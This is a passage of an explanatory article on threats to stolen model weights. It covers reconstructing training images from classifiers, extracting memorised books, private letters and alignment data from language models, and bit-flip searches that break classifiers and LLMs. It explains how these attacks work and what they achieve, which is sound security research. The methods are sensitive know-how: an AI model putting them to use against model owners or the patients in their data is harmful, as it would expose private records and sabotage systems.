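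Haim and colleagues admitted they couldn't fully explain why their search found real images when nothing guaranteed a unique answer. Refael and colleagues attribute its success to the attackers knowing the range of the pixels. To test that explanation, they trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin and started the searches at various distances from it. All the searches ended with the attack's objective between 330 and 332, but the further the starting distance was from 1, the further the best reconstructions were from the training points. This shows that the objective is a poor guide to accuracy. The experiment doesn't produce the perfect false solutions of the proof, because those would bring the objective to zero and none of the searches came close.

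In another experiment, they added a constant to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 training images and ran the search without any information about the pixel range. When they added 0.5, the reconstructions kept vague features of a few training images. When they added 5, the attack failed completely. Many of the results looked like averages of several images, as expected from merging.

Refael and colleagues suggest that owners could use a secret shift of this kind as a defence, though they concede that an attacker might infer it from the model. A thief who took the hospital's image-processing code along with the weights would find the shift in that code. The pixel range of an ordinary X-ray or photograph is also generally known. The result therefore counts more against reconstructing data in an unfamiliar format than against reconstructing pictures.

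### What extra knowledge can achieve

The false solutions can disappear with enough weights and the right assumptions. Iurada and colleagues study a "random features" model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while training adjusts the second. The first layer turns each image into a long list of numbers, called its features, and the trained weights are a weighted sum of the training images' features.

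Suppose a classifier is trained on $n$ images with $d$ pixel values each, and has far more than $dn$ trained weights. Iurada and colleagues consider sets of $n$ candidate images whose features can be combined to give the features of every training image. They prove that every candidate in such a set is close to a real training image, provided that all the images have the same known length and the neurons respond in a suitably nonlinear way.

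Each assumption removes a source of error. Knowing the length prevents simple splitting and merging, because the midpoint of two points on a sphere lies inside it. The nonlinear response excludes cases like $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the simple network. Without the nonlinear response, rescaled sums and differences of the training images would also pass the test.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows every combination of the training images' features, but the stolen weights provide only one. Iurada and colleagues showed experimentally that one can be enough. They trained on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks, for which $dn$ is 307,200. The reconstruction error fell once the network had about that many weights, and with ten times as many, all 100 reconstructions looked very similar to the originals. With ReLU neurons, some images can come out as negatives, because the features don't determine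 the sign. The method also worked well on ordinary two-layer networks and on deep residual networks, which contain the shortcuts that Haim and colleagues' theorem excludes.

Tansley and colleagues prove that when an attacker works from the trained weights of a wide enough random-features network, an exact solution contains a reconstruction near every training example. Each reconstruction is closer to its example than the smallest gap they assume between any two examples. The width their proof requires grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of examples, so the result is mainly evidence that recovery is possible in principle. The proof also assumes that the attacker finds the best solution, which no practical search can guarantee.

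Their more practical idea is to narrow the search. Real images tend to vary in far fewer directions than their pixel count would allow, and Tansley and colleagues find that the change in the first layer's weights approximately reveals the directions in which the training images vary. Restricting the candidates to those directions improved reconstruction on artificial data and on CIFAR-10.

This is compatible with the result of Refael and colleagues, who use the unused directions to create their most distant false datasets, because a search that ignores those directions can never reach such datasets. In the simple network, the search would set the second coordinate to zero because the second weight is zero, which is correct for $(1, 0)$. It would be wrong if the real data had been $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, 3)$, since their second coordinate does not affect the weights.

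### What the weights can reveal at all

Wynne asks which facts about the training data this kind of attack could ever recover. He starts with a Bayesian model, which assigns probabilities to a range of possible weights instead of keeping one final set. He treats an ordinary trained network as the special case in which one set of weights has all the probability.

In one example, the model estimates the average of some measurements. Any two datasets with the same number of points and the same total produce identical results, so the attacker can learn only those two facts. Another example fits a straight line to predict the test scores of 434 young children from their mothers' IQ scores. A perfect attack would recover the number of children and the sums of the scores, their squares and their products, which are used to calculate averages, spreads and correlations, but it would not recover any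 child's score.

For an ordinary network, Wynne shows that the attack compares the real and candidate datasets only through the total of their loss gradients. If $\ell(\theta^*, x)$ is the loss on example $x$ at the trained weights, the measure of similarity between two examples is

$$k(x, x') = \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^*, x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^*, x')$$

The attacker can't distinguish two datasets whose gradients add up to the same total. In a network with more weights, a dataset has to match more gradients, so fewer wrong datasets produce the same total. This fits the finding that wider networks leak more, although Wynne's theorem doesn't give the network size at which the gradients would identify an individual image.

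Iurada and colleagues' threshold gives a rough idea of that size. ResNet18 has 11.2 million parameters, and an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values. The number of parameters therefore equals $dn$, the total number of pixel values in the training set, at about 223 scans. The experiment that recovered all 100 pictures had ten parameters per pixel value, which for ResNet18 corresponds to only about 22 scans. A hospital that trained on 10,000 scans would far exceed both figures. But if it fine-tuned a public network with 300 million parameters on 500 scans, there would be about 12 parameters per pixel value.

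These figures are only rough limits. Neighbouring pixels in an X-ray are usually similar, so a scan contains fewer independent unknowns than pixels. Only scans on the margin count in Haim and colleagues' equation. The threshold also applies to recovering a whole dataset, but a thief who recovered just one scan would breach that patient's privacy.

### A training image or a typical one?

An attacker's reconstruction may show a realistic tumour that belongs to no patient, because the network has learned what tumours look like. Wynne counts this as a partial success, since the attacker learns what kind of data the owner used. This result is much less serious for the patients than the recovery of a real scan.

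Researchers often measure success with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. Haim and colleagues treat reconstructions above 0.4 as good. Wen and colleagues object that an attacker could score well by producing the same training image repeatedly, so they also measure coverage, the share of training images that are the closest match for at least one reconstruction. Other popular tests are easier to fool. For example, Wen and colleagues generated images that look like random noise but that a classifier assigned to the intended class with over 90% confidence.

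Wen and colleagues also require the attacker to choose the final reconstructions without looking at the training data. Haim and colleagues' displays of their 45 best images don't meet that standard. The displays show that the weights contained the images, but not that a thief could have identified them without the training data.

Wen and colleagues compared ten attacks, and none reconstructed a dataset exactly. The table gives some of their results for VGG16, a convolutional network, trained on 20,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. FID measures how much two collections of images differ overall, so lower is better.

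| Attack | Average SSIM | Coverage | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haim and colleagues' method | 0.047 | 24.3% | 315.2 |
| DeepDream | 0.346 | 6.8% | 370.4 |
| DeepInversion | 0.153 | 22.5% | 234.7 |
| PLGMI | 0.161 | 18.5% | 85.1 |

DeepDream follows the older approach of pushing the network's output to an extreme, with a penalty for unnatural noise. It has the highest SSIM in the table but the worst coverage and FID, so no single number can rank these attacks. Haim and colleagues' method does badly, but they had already found convolutional networks difficult. The table also averages over all reconstructions, whereas Haim and colleagues reported the best match for each training image.

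PLGMI produces the most realistic faces because it searches the outputs of an image generator that the attacker trained on similar photographs. The realism could come from those photographs instead of the stolen model. When Wen and colleagues gave the generator-based attacks a different collection of faces, the results were only moderately worse, which suggests that the model also contributes information. They also trained a network on a mixture of normal faces and faces with a black square in one corner. DeepInversion and Revealer, which like PLGMI uses a generator, both clearly reproduced the square. Because many training images shared the square, this is evidence of leakage about the training set as a whole, not about one person.

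Their clearest evidence about individuals comes from 1,000 faces they included in six training sets of increasing size. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which of the six resulting reconstructions looked most like each original. For PLGMI, it chose the reconstruction from the smallest set (1,000 images) for 325 faces and the one from the largest (20,000 images) for 68. The networks' average memorisation score fell from 1.0 with the smallest set to 0.3 with the largest.

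The difference between the counts grew, to 484 against 20, when Wen and colleagues pretrained the network on separate data before fine-tuning it on the target faces. In a direct comparison at the smallest size, GPT-4o chose the reconstruction from the fine-tuned network for 989 of the 1,000 faces. This adds to the concern about hospitals that fine-tune public models on a few scans. However, Wen and colleagues selected the reconstructions for this test by comparing them with the originals, so a thief without the originals would do worse.

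*Network Inversion for Extreme-Case Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, describes a method that aims to work more broadly. It is meant to recover images from classifiers with several classes, varied architectures and larger training sets, without using any similar data. The paper reports high similarity to the training images, measured by SSIM. This similarity alone can't show that the network leaked individual images, because a typical handwritten 7 will resemble some 7 in any large training set. A better test would also compare the reconstructions with similar images that the developer left out of training. If the reconstructions matched the training images more closely, the network must have retained something specific to those images. Without this test, Haim and colleagues' digits are weaker evidence than their animals and vehicles, which are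 still fairly persuasive because two photographs rarely share a subject, pose and background by chance.

A thief can't run that test without the training set. Refael and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Runkel and colleagues in which the outcome depended heavily on where the search started, and some searches produced plausible images that weren't in the training data. The thief can use membership inference to check candidates one at a time, but it is imperfect. Without it, a thief with 100,000 candidates from the hospital's classifier could have dozens of real scans and not know which they were.

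## What training text and images can be drawn out of a generative model's weights?

A thief can get training data out of a stolen language model by having it generate text, without solving equations. Some of the output repeats training documents word for word, but most of it is new, so the thief again has to work out which outputs are real training text. In published experiments, models have reproduced only a small share of their training text exactly, but one model reproduced nearly all of a famous novel.

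Suppose the hospital has taken a public language model and trained it further on its doctors' letters so that the model can draft new ones. The thief wants to read the original letters.

### Continuing a passage

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens that came next in the training documents. If it raises them far enough for a passage, the model has memorised that passage.

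The usual test takes 100 tokens from a known training document, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. The simplest version always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding, and gives a yes-or-no result. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example where this result is misleading. The correct token was the most likely one for the first 36 steps but only the second most likely at the next, so greedy decoding chose a wrong token and never returned to the passage. When tokens were instead picked at random according to their probabilities, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage.

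The early extraction attacks needed only a model's outputs. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could extract hundreds of training passages word for word, some of them rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got early versions of ChatGPT to repeat training text with simple, repetitive prompts, as *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recounts. These attacks find only the text a model happens to produce, whereas someone with the weights can measure how likely the model is to produce a given passage.

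### Calculating the probability directly

The probability of an exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} \Pr(x_t \mid \text{opening}, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the correct token at step $t$. To compute $p$, a program runs the whole passage through the model once and multiplies the probabilities of the correct token at each step, without generating any text. For a three-token continuation with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, $p$ is 0.36. Long continuations have a small $p$ unless the model assigns nearly every correct token a probability close to 1. At 90% per token, the probability of getting 50 in a row is about 0.5%.

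From $p$ it is easy to calculate how many attempts a thief would need. The chance of failing once is $1 - p$, and the chance of failing $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.01, at least one of 100 tries succeeds with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. To reach 99%, the thief needs 459 tries, or 4,603 if $p$ is 0.001.

Calculating $p$ requires the correct continuation. A model's owner can use the calculation to audit the model, as can an author who suspects that a model has memorised a book. A thief who has never seen the letters can't calculate $p$ for them, and has to generate text and then recognise the real letters in it. Hayes and colleagues point out that some secrets are easy to recognise, because an attacker can check a credit card number or phone number by other means.

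### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books each of 14 models had memorised. The developers had published the models' weights, so the researchers had the same access as a thief. The books came from Books3, a file-shared collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

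For each book, they took a window of 100 tokens and calculated $p$ for the last 50 given the first 50. They then moved the window forward ten characters and repeated the calculation until they reached the end of the book. They counted a passage as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%. The table gives the share of each of two novels that lay within passages where $p$ was above three higher thresholds.

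| Model | Book | $p$ at least 1% | $p$ at least 10% | $p$ at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
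| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights. The developers of all three models trained them on Books3, which contains both novels. Llama 3.1 70B memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim* but nearly all of the other novel. Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*. The amount memorised also differed between models of similar size. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, Qwen 2.5 72B about 6% and DeepSeek V1 67B about 4%, although it isn't known whether the last two were trained on Books3.

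Average extraction rates are a poor guide to how much of any single document a model has memorised. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate was about 0.6% in a random sample of passages from Books3, but the model had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

A longer prompt can reveal more of the training text. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B when they prompted it with 50 tokens of the novel, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. A thief who already has part of a document may therefore be able to extract more of the rest.

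Extracting a book in 50-token pieces is an impractical way to steal it, because the thief would need half of the book to supply the openings. Each missing piece might also take 1,000 tries, and the thief couldn't tell which try was right. But Cooper and colleagues recovered the whole *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from the first few words of its first chapter. They used beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step instead of only one. Their program fed the model's output back to it as the next prompt, and added a chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped. The result matched the real book with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers call this an extreme case, unlike the results for most of the other books they tested.

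### When does a match show memorisation?

A model can also continue a text correctly because the text is predictable. Anyone could complete "Yours sincerely" at the end of a hospital letter without having read the letter. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by comparing training text with similar text that the model can't have seen.

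Researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. Using greedy decoding, the model completed the next ten tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages. The rate for the newer text, which the researchers used to measure predictability, was 1.84%. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore have been ordinary prediction. Longer matches are much better evidence of memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second figure came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

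The comparison also shows that some attacks are weaker evidence of memorisation than they seem. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and treats success as a sign that the model memorised it. The researchers used this method to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It worked just as well for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, which the model could not have memorised because its training had ended long before.

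To measure memorisation of whole books, the researchers compared each one with a newer book by the same author that was not in the training data. Apart from quotations of older text, the highest probability Llama 3.1 70B gave any 50-token passage of a newer book was between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, depending on the author. A passage from a training book counted as memorised if its probability was higher than ordinary prediction would explain, even if the model would almost never produce it. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was likely enough for 100,000 tries to give a 95% chance of producing the exact text, which requires a probability of about 0.00003. At a probability of $10^{-21}$, a thief making 1,000 tries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for the same chance.

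Cooper and colleagues therefore call memorised text "extractable" only if someone could realistically get it out. The smaller figure is more useful to an owner worried about theft, although better search methods could raise it.

### Near misses

Exact matching misses copies with trivial differences, such as an extra space after a dash. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counts any continuation within five token changes of the original. There are far too many such variants to check one by one, so the program keeps the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step, extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens, and cuts the list back to 20. After the final step it has up to 800 complete continuations with their exact probabilities, and it adds up the probabilities of those close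 enough to the original.

Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of reproducing one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly, and at least a 71.6% chance when near copies were included. For OLMo 2 32B, counting near copies raised the share of extractable passages in Wikipedia text from its training data from 1.42% to 2.57%. Greedy decoding with exact matching had found 0.61%. The rates on newer articles stayed near zero, so the increase wasn't simply due to chance matches.

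A thief could run the same search without knowing the original text. Given the opening of a patient's letter, the search would return a ranked list of likely continuations, using about as much computation as generating 20 samples. The thief wouldn't know whether any of the continuations was real, but would have far fewer to check.

### Data from the last stages of training

Developers usually train a language model first on a huge collection of general text, then on smaller sets of questions and answers that teach it to be helpful, to reason or to refuse dangerous requests. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls these smaller sets alignment data. Developers often keep them secret because they give an advantage over competitors.

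The attack relies on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's in a chat. These markers typically enter training only in the later stages, so the model associates them with the later data. The researchers gave OLMo 2 13B only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model wrote a user's question followed by an answer. They repeated this a million times. Someone who holds the weights controls every input token, whereas a chat service normally adds the markers itself.

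Then they looked for the closest match to each output in the developer's published set of about 939,000 examples. In a sample of 100,000 outputs, almost none passed the usual threshold of 90% similarity when compared character by character. They found many more matches with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, one output repeated a training example's arithmetic problem and correct answer but changed several of the wrong options. It scored 0.699 on the character comparison and 0.986 on the embedding comparison. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching undercounts the extractable data by at least a factor of ten.

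Whether the looser measure is appropriate depends on what the thief wants. A competitor who wants good training questions can use a close paraphrase. The researchers trained a smaller model on about 930,000 extracted examples, and it roughly matched one trained on the originals on most of eight benchmarks, though it was clearly worse at following precise instructions. But a thief who wants private information learns nothing about a patient from a paraphrase of the patient's letter that has the wrong name and diagnosis.

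High similarity in meaning is also weaker evidence of memorisation than a verbatim match, because a model that has learned what school arithmetic problems look like will sometimes write one that closely resembles one of 939,000 examples. The best check would be to compare the outputs with similar examples that the developer left out of training, as with the handwritten digits reconstructed from image classifiers. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model that learned to reason by trial and error, reproduced a polynomial division problem from its training set exactly. This surprised Barbero and colleagues, because that kind of training rewards correct answers and doesn't directly teach a model to repeat the questions.

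### Selecting likely data from a public collection

The image attacks adjust pixels in small steps until the candidate images account for the weights. This doesn't work directly for text, because words can't be changed in small steps. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, avoid the problem by choosing from existing documents. Their method needs the weights of a public base model, $\theta_0$, and those of the fine-tuned model, $\theta_f$. The difference between them shows which way fine-tuning moved the weights.

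For each document $x$ in a public collection, the method calculates $g(x)$, the change that a training step on that document would make to the weights. It then measures how well this agrees with the real change:

$$\text{score}(x) = g(x) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

The method selects documents one at a time, so that their combined change to the weights points in the same direction as the change from fine-tuning. Taking the documents with the highest scores works badly because they tend to be alike. For example, if a model has two weights and both rose by 1 during fine-tuning, documents A and B might each change the weights by (1, 0.2), and document C by (0.2, 0.9). A and B have the highest scores, 1.2 each, against 1.1 for C. But A and B together give (2, 0.4), which mostly moves the first weight, while A and C give (1.2, 1.1), which is close to the direction of the fine-tuning change.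 To save computing, the method uses only the model's last layer and a compressed version of each document's change.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 news articles to sort news into four topics. Their method selected 1,000 passages from 10,000 Wikipedia texts, and the fine-tuned model labeled them. A new model trained on these passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 66% for one trained on a random selection and 88% for one trained on the real articles.

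The method selects passages from an existing collection, so it can't recover a sentence that the collection doesn't contain, and in this test the collection contained none of the real training articles. The selected passages were useful substitutes but were hardly more similar to the real data than random ones were. On a measure of distance from the real data, random selection scored 1.11, the method scored 1.07, and the real texts themselves scored 0.685.

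If the thief applied the method to the hospital's language model, it might pick out public articles about cancer treatment, and the thief would learn roughly what the letters were about. The method could reveal more if some of the real letters had already leaked. When Morris and colleagues mixed real training texts into the public collection, the selected texts came closer to the original data as the share of real texts grew. They conclude that an attacker may be able to locate training data this way, which would make the method similar to membership inference.

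### Image generators

Many image generators learn from real pictures to turn random noise into an image, removing the noise in steps guided by a caption. Different random starts usually give varied images for the same caption, but they can all end at nearly the same image if the generator has memorised the picture that went with that caption. A thief with the weights could look for memorised pictures by running a caption many times and checking whether the outputs barely differ.

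Extracted images are harder to confirm than extracted text. A copied picture rarely matches the original pixel for pixel, so the thief or researcher has to use a similarity score, which has the same weaknesses here as in the reconstruction experiments. If the hospital trained a model to generate artificial X-rays, two outputs could look alike because most healthy chests look alike. The extraction rates for books and Wikipedia articles don't indicate how often an image generator would copy a scan.

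### What makes a model memorise

Repetition is the best-established cause of memorisation. Each time a passage appears in training, the program adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce it, so a text that appears 100 times gets about 100 such adjustments. In the book study, Phi 4 could reproduce a few parts of a copyrighted book, even though its developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. Those parts were widely copied quotations, including passages from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Barbero and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to memorise an alignment example if similar examples appeared earlier in training.

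Larger models generally memorise more. In the study of near copies, Cooper and colleagues could extract 240 passages of *The Great Gatsby* from the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and 4,324 from the one with 70 billion. But at the 50% threshold, the much smaller Pythia 12B had memorised slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B. Among similar languages in multilingual models, those with less training text tended to show more memorisation, according to work described in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*.

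Fine-tuning on a small dataset may also increase the risk, since developers often train on such a dataset several times over. Morris and colleagues argue that models can easily memorise small datasets because the weights take up far more storage than the data. They don't test this, and a model with enough room to store its training data may not store any of it. The strongest support for a higher risk comes from the image classifiers in the previous section, where reconstructions were better when the network had been pretrained and then fine-tuned on few faces.

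The storage argument can apply even when the owner fine-tunes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base model. An adapter with 20 million weights at two bytes each is 40 megabytes, while 5,000 letters of 3,000 characters are about 15 megabytes. An adapter is also convenient to steal because it is a small file containing everything the model learned from the private data.

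Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text it memorised earlier. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning made chatbots reproduce memorised books that their safety training had suppressed. It cites two papers that report a similar effect after fine-tuning on text containing personal details.

### A rare private record

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training passages. Most of these rates come from public text, which other websites often copy, so they don't translate directly into a risk for one patient. A patient's letter is probably safer than the average suggests if it appears once in an enormous general collection, and probably less safe if the hospital used it for fine-tuning, in a set of a few thousand letters and over several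 passes. The closest evidence, from OLMo 2's alignment data, is mildly reassuring, since almost none of the outputs closely matched the wording of a training example. But the researchers gave that model no opening text to continue, whereas a thief might know a patient's name and the hospital's standard first paragraph.

The thief also doesn't need the whole letter. Suppose it contains a random nine-digit patient number. A model that wasn't trained on the number would give it a probability of about one in a billion. If the stolen model gives it a probability of 1% after the patient's name, ten million times higher, that is strong evidence of memorisation, even though the number is only a few tokens long.

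In 459 tries, the correct number would appear four or five times on average. If the other guesses were scattered at random, hardly any would appear twice, so the thief could pick out the correct number without having seen the letter. A number that appeared in many of the training letters, such as the hospital's own phone number, would also come up repeatedly. The thief would have to rule it out, perhaps by trying the same prompt with other patients' names.

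## How does an attacker who knows the weights find the bits that ruin a model?

An attacker with a copy of the weights can test bit flips on it before attacking the real model. They estimate how much each possible flip would raise the model's loss, try the most promising ones on the copy, keep the most damaging one and repeat. In software simulations, this kind of search has ruined a common image classifier by flipping 13 of its more than 93 million bits, and several language models by flipping one bit in each. These attacks are untargeted, so they would make the hospital's tumour classifier unreliable without letting the attacker choose which mistakes it made. To choose the mistakes, the attacker would need to search with a different loss.

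### What one flip does to a weight

The effect of a flip depends on the number format and the position of the bit. In 8-bit storage, a weight stored as 5 is 00000101. The leftmost bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns 5 into −123, while flipping the rightmost bit turns 5 into 4. The result always stays between −128 and 127. If the model multiplies stored numbers by a scale of 0.02 to get its weights, one flip can change a weight by at most 128 × 0.02, or 2.56.

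Sixteen-bit floating point allows much larger jumps. It stores 0.1 as about 1.6 × 2⁻⁴. The format adds 15 to the exponent before storing it, so −4 becomes 11, or 01011 in binary. Flipping the first of these five bits gives 11011, or 27, which stands for an exponent of 12. The weight jumps from about 0.1 to 6,552, which is 65,536 times as large. Nearly all the weights in a typical network are between −2 and 2, and every weight in that range has a 0 in that position.

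Rakin, He and Fan (2019) introduced the search in *Bit-Flip Attack* and found that one flip of this kind in a randomly chosen weight was enough to make ResNet-18 fail. They considered floating-point networks too easy a target and concentrated on 8-bit networks, which random flips are much less likely to ruin. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, 100 random flips lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by less than one percentage point.

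### One step of the search

The search uses the same slopes as training. For each bit, the attacker multiplies the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight by the change in the weight that the flip would cause:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} \cdot \Delta w$$

Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss for every weight, and the stored bits determine $\Delta w$, the change in a weight when one of its bits is flipped. The attacker can use these to estimate, for all the bits in the model at once, how much flipping each one would change the loss.

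Suppose a layer has a scale of 0.02 and the attacker is comparing two of its weights. One is stored as 5 and has a gradient of 0.3. The other is stored as −40 (11011000 in binary) and has a gradient of 0.2.

| Stored weight | Gradient | Value of flipped bit | New stored weight | Change in weight | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | −128 | −123 | −2.56 | −0.77 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 64 | 69 | +1.28 | +0.38 |
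| −40 | 0.2 | −128 | 88 | +2.56 | +0.51 |

Both gradients are positive, so raising either weight raises the loss. Flipping the top bit of 5 lowers the weight, which by this estimate would improve the model. The most damaging flip for that weight is the bit worth 64. Flipping the top bit of −40 does more damage, so the attacker chooses it even though that weight has the smaller gradient.

These estimates can be badly wrong, because a slope describes small changes and a flip of the top bit is a large one. The earlier network, with a single weight of 0.5, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 3, has a loss of 4 and a slope of −8. Raising the weight by 2.56 takes it to 3.06, so the answer overshoots to 6.12 and the loss grows to about 9.7. By the estimate, the loss should have fallen by about 20, which is impossible because it can't go below zero.

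The attacker therefore has to test the candidates. In Rakin and colleagues' method, the attacker takes the most promising bit in one layer, flips it on the offline copy, measures the loss on some sample images and restores the bit. The attacker repeats this for every layer, then makes the flip that raised the loss most. That flip changes the gradients throughout the network, so the attacker recalculates them before choosing the next bit.

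The sample images need no labels, because the attacker can use the undamaged network's answers as the correct ones. Rakin and colleagues used 256 images for ImageNet, and the attack was only slightly weaker with 16. They assumed the attacker had no access to the training data. Someone with the hospital's weights could probably carry out the attack with a few public chest X-rays.

The table gives the median number of flips, over five runs, that brought each 8-bit network's ImageNet accuracy below 0.2%. Guessing would score 0.1%.

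| Network | Stored weight bits | Accuracy before | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

ResNet-50 has more than twice as many bits as ResNet-18 but needed fewer flips, so the larger network was no safer. The number of flips varied between runs because each run drew different sample images. On CIFAR-10, for example, an 8-bit ResNet-32 took from 8 to 31 flips. Rakin and colleagues made all these flips in software. *DeepHammer* later attempted the same kind of attack in real memory.

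### Why the attacker needs the weights

Without gradients, an attacker would have to try the flips one by one. ResNet-18 has about 93.5 million weight bits, which form more than four thousand trillion pairs, and the attack needs 13 bits that work together. Gradients reduce the search to one test per layer in each round, or about 270 tests for 21 layers and 13 rounds, all run on the attacker's own computer. An attacker without the weights has no gradients for the victim's model and no copy to test on, although a few newer attacks, such as the one in *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025), are designed to work without them.

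Random damage is even less likely to ruin a language model. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave each bit in most of Qwen2.5-7B's 8-bit weights a 0.03% chance of flipping, or about 15.7 million flips per trial. They counted the model as broken if its perplexity rose above 100. A perplexity of 100 is equivalent to choosing each next token from 100 equally likely ones. The model broke in 3.4% of 1,000 trials. Llama 2 7B, a model of about the same size, broke in 0.1%.

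If a single bit flip caused each failure, a rough estimate from these figures is that Qwen2.5-7B has about 115 fatal bits among roughly 52 billion, so a random flip would hit one about once in 450 million attempts. If some failures needed several flips together, fatal bits are even rarer.

### Ruining a language model with one flip

The 2019 search also works on language models. When Liu and Chen ran it on eight models with 125 million to 14 billion weights, all in 8-bit format, between 2 and 18 flips pushed each model's perplexity above 100. The main additional requirement is memory. Almalky and colleagues estimate that calculating the gradients for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 takes about 68 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end graphics processor.

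Newer methods are designed to do more damage with fewer flips. GenBFA (2024) uses an evolutionary search, which starts with many sets of candidate bits and repeatedly combines and varies the most damaging ones. *SilentStriker* (2025) reports that three flips chosen this way lowered the score of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B from 67% to 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) aims to ruin a model with a single bit flip. It considers only flips that keep a weight within the range of values already in its layer. In a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, for example, 0.5 may become −0.5 through a flip of its sign bit, but it may not become 32,768, the result of flipping its top exponent bit in the 16-bit format FP16. One reason for this limit is that enormous values can cause numerical errors that stop the program. The danger is greater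 in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format common in language models, because it has eight exponent bits and FP16 has five. Flipping the top exponent bit in BF16 turns 0.1 into about 3.4 × 10³⁷.

The method gives each weight a score:

$$\text{score}(w) = \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} \right| \cdot \max_{b} |\Delta w_b|$$

Here $\Delta w_b$ is the change from flipping bit $b$, and the maximum is over the allowed flips. No allowed change can exceed the width of the layer's range, so the program goes through each layer's weights from the steepest gradient to the flattest and moves on to the next layer once the gradient times that width is too small to enter the current top 100. For Qwen3-14B, it calculated 15,569 scores instead of 14.8 billion. The program then tries each of the 100 best candidates on the copy and keeps the most damaging. The whole search took about 18 minutes on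 one graphics processor.

The score ignores the direction of the change. In the earlier example, it would rank the weight stored as 5 (0.77) above the one stored as −40 (0.51), as long as −123 was within the layer's range. The test would then show whether the flip raised or lowered the loss. Leaving the direction to the test seems sensible, because the slope is a poor guide to the effect of a large jump.

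The table gives some of the MMLU results. The last column shows how many of the 100 candidates could individually push accuracy below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

| Model | Format | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Single flips that were enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | BF16 | 1 | 71% | 0% | 8 |
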